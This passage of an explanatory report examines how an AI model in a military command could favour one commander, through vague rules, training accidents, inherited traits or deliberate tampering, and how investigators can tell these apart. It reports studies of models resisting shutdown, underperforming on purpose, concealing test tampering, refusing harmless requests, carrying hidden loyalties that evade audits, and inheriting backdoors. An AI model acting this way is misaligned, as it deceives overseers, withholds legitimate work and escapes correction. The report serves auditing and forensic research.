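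When the guidance was ambiguous, each company's models tended to lean in a consistent direction. For example, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok put more on efficiency. This would be expected if training settles what the text leaves open, but the companies also use different data and graders, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Some disagreements didn't come from a specification, such as when a separate safety filter caused Claude 4 Opus to refuse many harmless biology questions.

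Agreement between models can also make a vague rule look clear. OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues thought the document called for presenting any side of a debate. Likewise, if every model from the hypothetical contractor sides with A, the rule may still be vague, and the models may agree only because they had the same graders.

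### When a restriction is disclosed

A model can also frustrate a commander by following its supplier's published policy when the customer rejects it. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting over such a policy since early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from military contracts.

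On CNBC on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples of uses that Anthropic's terms ruled out. In March, speaking about a supplier he didn't name, he had said the Pentagon would not let one company set policies beyond those Congress had passed, according to iTnews. In a court petition on 13 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that upholding the designation gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

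The two sides disagree about who may limit the military's use of a model. But unlike a secret loyalty to A, the limits are disclosed openly and apply no matter which officer is asking.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the designation, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first statute and found that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, which it held doesn't require hostile intent.

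*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government use, after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A supplier can therefore receive this designation even if no one has shown that it tampered with a model. Designation of the hypothetical contractor under the second statute would not be evidence that anyone there had planted a preference for A.

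The case is still open. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear it. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

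Even a disclosed restriction can produce a log in which the model seems to favor one commander. If the hypothetical supplier barred the surveillance of civilians, and B often wanted drones to watch the town outside the base, the model would turn B down more often and A would win more disputes. Investigators should check B's rejected requests against the supplier's terms before they look for someone who tampered with the model.

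### What ambiguity predicts

If the vague rule caused the bias, the model should favour A's post rather than A. It should start siding with B if the two officers exchange jobs, and it should favour a newcomer who takes over the task force as much as it favoured A. However, if A was the task-force commander in every labelled example, the model may have learned to favour the name along with the post, without any tampering. Investigators can check for this by reading the examples.

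If the rule is unclear, careful human readers should also disagree about how to apply it. Investigators could remove the names from the 200 disputes and ask officers with no ties to either headquarters to decide them under the same rule. Officers from A's headquarters would be unsuitable because their shared habits could make a vague rule look clear. If the independent officers disagree about who should get the drones, the rule left the choice open. If nearly all of them would have given B the drones in many of the 172 disputes that A won, the rule was clearer than it seemed and the model departed from it. Disagreement among the officers wouldn't rule out tampering, since someone might have left the rule vague on purpose or planted a preference where it would be hardest to notice.

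Finally, a clear rule should remove the tilt toward A in the disputes it covers. If the command adds a sentence that gives B, the garrison commander, every flight within ten kilometres of the base, B should win the disputes over those flights when investigators rerun them. A's advantage may persist in the others. If the model still sides with A against the explicit rule, vagueness alone is a poor explanation. But the new sentence may not overcome a habit the model learned in training, so investigators should retrain a copy on labels that follow the rule before they conclude that the tilt has another cause.

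## How favoritism can arise from training that nobody corrupted

A model can learn to favor one commander even when the rule is clear and the graders are honest. Its training records may contain a misleading coincidence, it may generalize a narrow lesson into a broad disposition, or it may draw on what it has learned about its maker or a prominent person.

### A coincidence in the exercise records

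Suppose the contractor in the hypothetical case also trained the model on records of 100 past exercises. In each exercise, A and B gave conflicting orders, and an umpire marked one order correct. The rules gave the final say to whoever ran the exercise. A ran 90 of the exercises and B ran 10, so the umpire rightly marked A's orders correct in 90 records and B's in 10.

The rule "follow whoever runs the exercise" fits all 100 of these marks, while "follow A" fits 90. If the records show who ran each exercise, training should favor the first rule. But if the contractor's software dropped that detail when it turned the records into training text, A's name may be the best clue left. Suppose the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. A model that gives the two officers even odds then has a penalty of 0.69 per record. Giving A a 90 percent chance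 lowers the average to 0.33, so training pushes the model towards A's name.

A's name is then a *spurious correlation*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Like the unclear rule, it could explain the whole log. A model that imitated these records would side with A in about 180 of the 200 disputes, with a standard deviation of about 4. The actual count, 172, is within two standard deviations.

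Keeping the missing detail in the records would help less than it seems, because the two rules give the same answer in 90 of them and the model can learn the difference only from the 10 that B ran. If those 10 were all small supply drills, the model might learn to follow A except in supply drills. Investigators should also ask how the contractor chose the exercises. If it used every exercise from a given year, nobody selected them to help A, but if someone picked these 100 from a longer list, that selection could be the tampering.

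OpenAI has described an accident of this kind in its own models. With GPT-5.1, the models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

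If a reward in one part of training can spread a figure of speech, a reward in the exercise data could spread a preference for A. The goblins were easier to trace than that preference would be, because OpenAI had all the records and the word was conspicuous.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Researchers have studied this kind of spread most closely in *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on programming requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or talked of taking over the world in response to questions unrelated to programming.

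Their controls suggest that the code alone was not responsible. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Models seem to learn a broader lesson from insecure code when it implies that the assistant is deceiving the user. They could likewise learn more from exercise records than the writers intended if the records imply something about whom the assistant serves.

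How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study reported misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a counterpart trained on secure code. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs.

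They also found that the misalignment appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it emerged, the models had already learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding skill. So if the hypothetical model's preference for A appears suddenly near the end of training, that is weak evidence that someone added something at that point, because the same data may have taken that long to have the effect.

The narrow training need not involve anything dangerous. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that training GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions raised its average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.07 to 0.71. Training it instead on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised the score to 0.39. These scores describe the models at their worst, because the prompts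 were written to provoke harmful replies and the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each. Training the models again on correct answers and secure code lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.24 respectively, still well above the original 0.07.

Researchers disagree about why such lessons spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three accounts: training may strengthen a misaligned persona the model already contains, the model may respond to the intent the data implies, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. Other evidence suggests that the original model matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal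 activity before the narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a paper from December 2025, concerns data that contains no bad behavior. Domingues and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that individually harmless facts can misalign a model if together they imply a persona. In the hypothetical case, exercise records might show the assistant drafting A's letters, recalling A's preferences and using A's nickname. None of the records contains an instruction to obey A, but together they portray a devoted aide to A, and the model might act like one in a dispute over drones.

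That possibility does not rule out tampering, because an attacker could assemble such records on purpose. An attacker could go further with an *inductive backdoor*, in which the model infers the trigger or the response from a pattern instead of copying it from an example. As with other disguised data, investigators would learn more by examining how someone selected the records than by reading them one at a time.

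How far a lesson spreads also depends on the context in which the model learned it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) relates the spread to how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the model's default persona. If every exercise record began by assigning the model the role of a planner on A's staff, what it learned might stay within that role or also affect its ordinary behavior. The operator could then see a preference for A in some deployments and none in others.

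Domingues and colleagues report that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. If the contractor noticed the preference for A and tried in good faith to train it away, any remaining preference might appear only in certain situations and look like a backdoor with a trigger.

All these experiments measured harmful or hostile behavior. They make an accidental preference for a commander plausible, but investigators can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

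### A trait inherited from another model

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that the student can pick up the teacher's traits even when the text has nothing to do with them, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example of how to test for this. Researchers give the teacher the instruction "My favorite color is emerald" and ask it for ten integers from 0 to 99. They train the student on many such lists without showing it the instruction, then ask the student for its favorite color. If the training has made it more likely to answer "emerald", subliminal learning has occurred.

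Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the student and teacher start with the same weights. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's weights then differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is ‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move, even if the prompts only ask for numbers, and it can also acquire other behavior that Δ produces in the teacher.

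Papers disagree on whether the two models need the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argues that they do, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reports transfer between models that did not share starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. Investigators therefore shouldn't rule out inheritance just because the two models come from different families, although it is more plausible when they share one.

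The experiments also don't show what the student inherits. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier studies used teachers that liked the thing being tested, such as owls, so they couldn't tell whether a student had come to like owls or had only become quicker to mention them. Similarly, a model that mentions A more often than B doesn't necessarily prefer A's orders.

A preference inherited from another model could easily look planted. In the hypothetical case, suppose A's headquarters used an older model whose standing instructions put A's missions first, which was reasonable for a staff assistant. The contractor then borrowed that model to write thousands of routine flight schedules as training data. The new model starts to favor A by name, although A is obscure and hardly appears in public text. The preference can be traced to one batch, which one engineer uploaded,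 and nothing in the batch explains it. An investigator would expect to find the same evidence if an insider had disguised poisoned data.

The older model's history could distinguish accident from deliberate tampering. Accident becomes more likely if the older model favors A, its instructions predate the plan to train a new model, and the contractor used it for many unrelated jobs. Tampering becomes more likely if someone wrote the instructions favoring A shortly before generating the batch and removed them afterwards.

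### What a model knows about its maker

A model can also favor someone because of what it has learned about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company tied to whatever identity they were given. A line added to the standing instructions told each model which model it was, sometimes falsely, and a false line reversed the preference. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, strongly preferred its supposed maker, an invented company called Ramp AI.

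Nobody can have planted a preference for a company that didn't exist, so the models must have combined a general tendency to favor their own side with one sentence about which side that was. In the hypothetical case, a line such as "You are the planning assistant of A's task force" might be enough to bias the model towards A, and the clerk who wrote it might have meant only to describe the deployment.

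Grok 4 is the best-known case of a deployed model searching for its owner's opinions before giving its own. On 11 July 2025, two days after the model's release, Willison asked it to name in one word the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (*Grok*, 2025). Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Elon Musk's stance and searched his posts on X before answering "Israel". Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration. But the model did not look up Musk when someone asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

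The behavior varied between runs and with the wording of the question. In one run that Willison cites, Grok responded to the same question by searching for its own earlier statements, and it answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a range of sources and wrote a long comparison of both sides. It seems to have looked for Musk's opinion mainly when asked for its own.

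Grok's system instructions, which it repeated on request, did not mention Musk. They told it to consult sources representing all sides of a controversial question and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Willison guessed that the model had connected the facts that it was Grok, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

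This explanation is plausible, and the self-preference experiment supports it, but public evidence does not prove it. The tests were a handful of conversations, so nobody outside xAI knows how often the model consulted Musk's views. Its visible reasoning shows that it searched for them but not what in its training made it likely to do so. Graders might have rewarded answers that matched Musk's opinions, whether or not they meant to. This is plausible because The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's efforts to make Grok a challenger to what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. xAI also had an obvious interest in calling the behavior an accident, and at the time it had not published a system card, the document in which developers describe a model's training and tests.

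The change to the instructions doesn't show what caused the searches either. It could suppress them whatever their cause, and favoritism towards Musk appeared again in another form. In November 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) described emphatic claims in Grok's output that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Pentagon has since agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil.

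### Insecure code for groups that Beijing disfavors

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, has drawn accusations of higher-stakes favoritism. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) compares the code R1 wrote for different customers. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and ran each combination five times. With no description, 19 percent of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

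CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits when companies worry about the safety of AI-written code. Its numbers are also less dramatic than they first appear. Industrial control systems are risky whoever runs them. In earlier figures from its tests, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* relays from the *Washington Post*, 22.8 percent of answers for such systems were flawed when the request named no group. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the industrial setting accounted for almost half of the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, and mentioning Tibet added the remaining 4.4 percentage points.

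Each description produced 250 answers, so 22.8 percent would be 57 flawed answers and 27.2 percent would be 68, a difference of 11. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 10, so chance would often produce a gap this large. The tests as a whole may still show a real effect, since CrowdStrike found several significant differences. But Uren suspects CrowdStrike highlighted its worst results, because it gave an exact rate for control systems in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

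In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the online author gersonkroiz reports trying four methods with a collaborator to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and seeing no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. This does not refute the finding. One test used only 100 answers per trigger, too few to reliably detect a rise from 19 to 27 percent, which would be about 1.4 standard errors. The pair had no security background and lacked some details of the original method. In one of their datasets, the grader judged 85 percent of the ordinary code vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

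The evidence that R1 treats some groups differently is stronger for refusals. It declined 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases, it planned the code in full in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the weights. But this doesn't show whether someone trained the model to refuse this group by name or whether the model generalized from other political training.

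At least four explanations could account for the insecure code:

- DeepSeek may have sabotaged the code on instructions from the Chinese government. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model specifically to write insecure code.
- The training data may be uneven. Code from projects in Tibet might be of lower quality than code from American ones, or someone might have tampered with it.
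- Political training may have had an unplanned effect. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to that end may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general. CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code might be emergent misalignment of this kind.
- Irrelevant information in a prompt may make the model's work worse whatever group it names, as a Slashdot reader suggested.

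The largest reported effect is better explained by an association with bad things than by loyalty to Beijing. When the request said that the Islamic State would run the control system, the share of flawed answers rose to 42.1 percent. Western models also refuse to help that group. But a saboteur could have targeted both the Islamic State and China's opponents.

Outside tests could not distinguish between these explanations because all four predict worse code when a prompt names one of these groups. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to identify the cause. The model's weights are public, but its training data, the graders' instructions and the earlier checkpoints are not. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, but this political slant is equally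 consistent with sabotage and with a side effect of political training.

The result can even depend on which copy of a model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. R1's answers differed consistently from those of the comparison models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. An investigator who tested only the Amazon version might have missed the pattern.

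CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers. This model often showed even stronger biases than R1. Someone who examined only the smaller model might blame the people who trained it, although the bias probably came from R1's answers.

### What emergence predicts

If the hypothetical preference emerged by itself, the model should favor A most in disputes that resemble the exercises and less as the resemblance fades. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that behavior trained in one domain spreads to another at a steady rate. Once the researchers had put the rates on a suitable scale, results from different model families and sizes fell close to a straight line for each pair of domains. If such a line held here, investigators could use A's advantage in exercise scenarios to estimate its advantage in drone disputes. A far larger advantage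 than estimated would need another explanation. But the slope depended on which layers of the model the researchers trained, so investigators would need to know which layers the contractor had trained.

An emergent preference should also spill over to people who resemble A. As with an unclear rule, a habit tied to A's post would carry over to A's successor, while one tied to A's name might favor another officer who shares it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found similar spillover in inherited traits, since a student model trained on a teacher model's numbers often became more likely to name related traits. This result also suggests that an attacker who implants a preference for A through disguised data may produce a weaker preference for officers like A, so spillover alone cannot prove that the preference is emergent.

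The strength of the preference should follow the officer's prominence in the data that produced it, so investigators have to measure prominence in the right dataset. If the model favors A because A is famous, it should favor other famous generals too, roughly in proportion to how much public text praises them or shows people obeying them. If the exercise records are responsible, fame should matter little, and the model should favor an unknown officer who ran 90 exercises over a celebrated one who ran none. This prediction follows from how training works, but the experiments described here did not test it directly. A strong preference for an officer who is rare in the public text, the exercise records and the output of any teacher model would be hard to explain as an accident.

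## Behavioral tests that tell the explanations apart

Investigators can find out what drives a preference by changing one detail of a dispute and running the model again. They first need to know how strong the preference is and whether they can reproduce it.

The hypothetical model follows A in 172 of 200 disputes, or 86 percent. Another 200 disputes would give a slightly different share, so investigators need a range as well. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting limits on a proportion, has its two ends at

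[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of disputes and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Here the interval runs from about 80.5 to 90.1 percent, so even its lower end is far from an even split. The formula treats the disputes as independent. If dozens of them concerned the same convoy and the model handled them all alike, the real uncertainty would be larger.

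The next step is to rerun the 200 disputes unchanged. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different decisions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by drawing 30 responses to each prompt and comparing how often a behavior occurs.

The reliability of a rerun depends on the records it is based on. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations*, built a tool that extracts and correlates the files that OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, leaves on a computer. They still count the model's randomness and the reconstruction of context among the main difficulties. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis that calls this randomness a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

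To rerun the decisions in the hypothetical case, investigators would need the exact version of the model and the standing instructions, roster and messages as they stood at each decision. If the model consulted a live weather feed, they would also have to simulate its output. A rerun in which A wins about 172 disputes would be close enough to the original to test. If A won only 110, something missing from the rerun probably caused much of the preference, and investigators should look for it before they test anything else.

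### From a suspicious action to its cause

*Model forensics* is the study of why a model acted as it did. *Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-step protocol for it. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect possible explanations. They then test those explanations by changing the prompt or the environment. Nobody knows for certain why a model did something, so the researchers accept an explanation only when independent experiments support it.

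They practised on six environments, simulated settings in which a model carries out a task and sometimes does something worrying. Singh and Kroiz describe four such investigations in an online post signed with their first names, Aditya and Gerson:

- A model polishing a fundraising email discovers that the company's main client uses its product to track an ethnic minority. Sometimes it warns the investors.
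- A model taking a test finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself admits making the questions too easy, to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. Sometimes it conceals the tampering.
- A model that has to find a secret number from unreliable hints learns which file contains it. Sometimes it opens the file.
- A model reads that scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic will lead developers to remove its abilities. Sometimes it gives wrong answers on purpose.

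Each action, like the preference for A, has both innocent and sinister explanations. The main tool in all four investigations was the *counterfactual test*, in which researchers change one feature of the situation and rerun the model to see whether that feature caused the behavior. The original and changed versions are *matched controls* for each other because they are otherwise identical.

Such a test shows what in the situation triggers a behavior but not what in training produced it, a distinction Karvonen and colleagues draw explicitly. The tests can still help with attribution, because a model tends to learn different things under tampering, an unclear rule and an unplanned generalization. The table shows what each explanation would predict in the hypothetical case.

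| Test | Implantation | Ambiguous specification | Emergent generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the names, keep the posts | A still wins most disputes | B wins most, because B now holds the favored post | A wins if the model learned the name, B if it learned the post |
| Replace A with similar officers | Little or no preference for them | The same preference for whoever holds the post | Some preference for officers like A, unless the training data singled out A's name |
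| Add a rule to refer disputes upward | A still wins some disputes if the preference is strong | The model refers nearly all of them | A strong habit survives in some disputes |
| Raise the stakes for A | A wins more often if the model promotes A's interests | No change beyond the normal weight of an urgent mission | Little change, unless the model has learned to act as A's aide |
| Remove signs of testing | A wins more often if someone designed the preference to pass tests | No change | No change, unless earlier training taught the model to hide favoritism in tests |

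These predictions assume the simplest form of each cause. As noted earlier, a failed tampering attempt can make the model favor a whole post, and an innocent misreading of the specification can make it favor one named person.

### Exchanging the names

In the first test, A takes over the garrison and B the task force, while every order, deadline and aircraft stays with its post. If the model prefers whoever runs the mission, B should now win about 172 disputes and A about 28. In the hypothetical result, A still wins 160 of 200 (80 percent, interval 73.9 to 85.0 percent), so most of the preference follows the name rather than the post.

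The model mostly rejects A's original orders when they carry B's name. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation of the log, that A's orders were more urgent or arrived first. It also rules out a pure preference for the task-force post, and therefore the idea that the model merely reads "responsible commander" as "mission commander".

The post may still have a small effect. Suppose the name and the post each change A's odds of winning by a fixed factor. With A at the task force, both raise the odds, which are 172 to 28, or 6.1. With A at the garrison, the name raises the odds and the post lowers them, and they are 160 to 40, or 4. The name then changes the odds by a factor of √(6.1 × 4), or about 5, and the post by √(6.1/4), or about 1.2. The post could also have no effect. If the two runs were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 or more disputes about one time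 in nine.

Names can have large effects on a model for trivial reasons. Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a script containing a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names suggested a range, and the model relied on them instead of the arithmetic.

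They also warn that an edit can change several things at once, and that some outputs shift after small rewordings for no apparent reason, as a story's heroine might change from Sarah to Anna. They therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Exchanging the names in the hypothetical case counts as effective, because the task-force commander's share falls from 86 to 20 percent. Investigators should also make a change that ought not to matter, such as giving the drone a new serial number, and check that A still wins about 172.

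Investigators should make the exchange everywhere the name appears, because a single line in the standing instructions that ties the model to A could preserve the preference. They should then repeat the test without the roster and the optional instructions.

A model can also associate a name with other information. If public text describes A as a general and B as a colonel, the model may be deferring to rank. Investigators can test this by stating in both versions that the two officers have the same rank and seniority.

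Aditya and Gerson faced a similar complication in the investigation of the tampered test. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of R1. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer, the rate fell to 7.4 percent, a much steeper drop than in the other models. Two possible explanations were that R1 tries to act consistently with its earlier self and that it finds its own notes more credible. But R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2 and 16.6 percent, which counts against the second explanation.

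### Replacing A with someone similar

The second test replaces A with other officers who have the same rank and post, comparable careers and about as many mentions in public text. In the hypothetical result, the model divides the disputes about evenly between them and B. This agrees with the first test. If the post gives its holder odds of only 1.2 to 1, a substitute should win about 110 of 200 disputes, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

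General explanations now look weak. If the model had learned a pattern from military writing, it should have favored any task-force commander. If it tended to defer to famous generals, it should have favored the substitutes, who were equally famous. It should also have favored them if graders had interpreted an unclear rule according to the commander's post. A test of 200 disputes can miss a small spillover that shifts preferences by a few percentage points.

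The remaining explanations all involve A's name in the training data or the deployment documents. They include planted examples, the lopsided exercise records, text from an older model that favored A, and labelled examples that always put A in charge of the task force. Further substitutions can't tell them apart, because all of these explanations would lead the model to favor the same name.

Substitution works when researchers already know a model's loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger examined model organisms in three sizes that encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of conversations that met the conditions for it, but in at most 1 percent when another politician was substituted. Auditors who knew both the politician and the conditions also questioned one of the models. The loyalty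 showed in 18 percent of its answers about the favored politician and in 4 to 8 percent of its answers about four others.

The swap is informative only if the behavior appears often enough. In a separate audit, an automated auditor knew the politician but not the conditions, and exchanging politicians made no meaningful difference because the loyalty rarely showed. Auditors can also see loyalty that isn't there. When automated auditors knew everything, they got loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits even from the smallest original model, which had no loyalty. The preference in the hypothetical case appears in most ordinary disputes, which helps investigators, but they should still run the same tests on an earlier version of the model that they have reason to trust.

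Knowing whose name to test is the harder problem. Without the politician's name, Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not find the loyalty, even when they knew the conditions that set it off. They tried five techniques, from direct questions to starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique and model. Finding no sign of the loyalty in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, but every combination gave the same result. Once the auditors knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of responses from the three main models.

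Questioning also fails to reveal other hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) assembled 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not confess when asked directly. If the hypothetical model denied favoring A, investigators should give the denial little weight.

The hypothetical investigators already have A's name from the flight log, a lead that Lamerton and Roger's auditors lacked. Investigators without such a lead could put every officer on the roster into the same set of disputes and look for names that win too often. With 50 officers and a 5 percent threshold for chance results, they should expect two or three false alarms, so they would have to retest any suspicious name on new disputes.

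### Adding an explicit rule

If vagueness causes a behavior, a clear instruction should remove it. The best-known example is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

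Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated the same kind of setting, which Palisade Research had introduced. The DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

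One commenter in the online discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong word. The model might recognize that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. If so, the clarified instruction would have outweighed the model's tendency to avoid shutdown without showing that the tendency was absent. Another commenter doubted that the original instruction was ambiguous.

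The reply to the critic distinguished a narrow tendency from a general one. A model with the narrow tendency resists shutdown because it has a particular task to finish, while a model with the general one has learned in training to preserve itself whenever it can. According to the reply, the results are fully consistent with the narrow tendency alone, though they don't rule out the general one. A researcher on the original experiments has since said that both teams attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

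Clarification had nearly as strong an effect on the models that gave wrong answers in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1's reasoning suggested that it interpreted the warning about high scores as a hint that the user wanted it to do badly. When Aditya and Gerson clarified that the user did not want this, R1's rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 percent to zero. They are less confident that o3 had misunderstood the user in the same way, because they could not read its full reasoning.

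In the hypothetical case, investigators add the instruction "refer any dispute between commanders to their common superior". The model still gives A the drones in 90 of 200 disputes (45 percent, with an interval from 38.3 to 51.9 percent), down from 172 before the change. The instruction roughly halved A's wins, whereas clarification almost eliminated the behavior in the shutdown and arithmetic experiments. Unclear instructions may have contributed to the preference for A, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

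The model may simply be bad at following the new rule. Investigators can test this by giving the same instruction in disputes between two officers for whom it has no preference. If it fails to refer about half of those disputes, the 90 decisions for A are weak evidence of loyalty. If it refers nearly all of them, the disobedience is specific to A.

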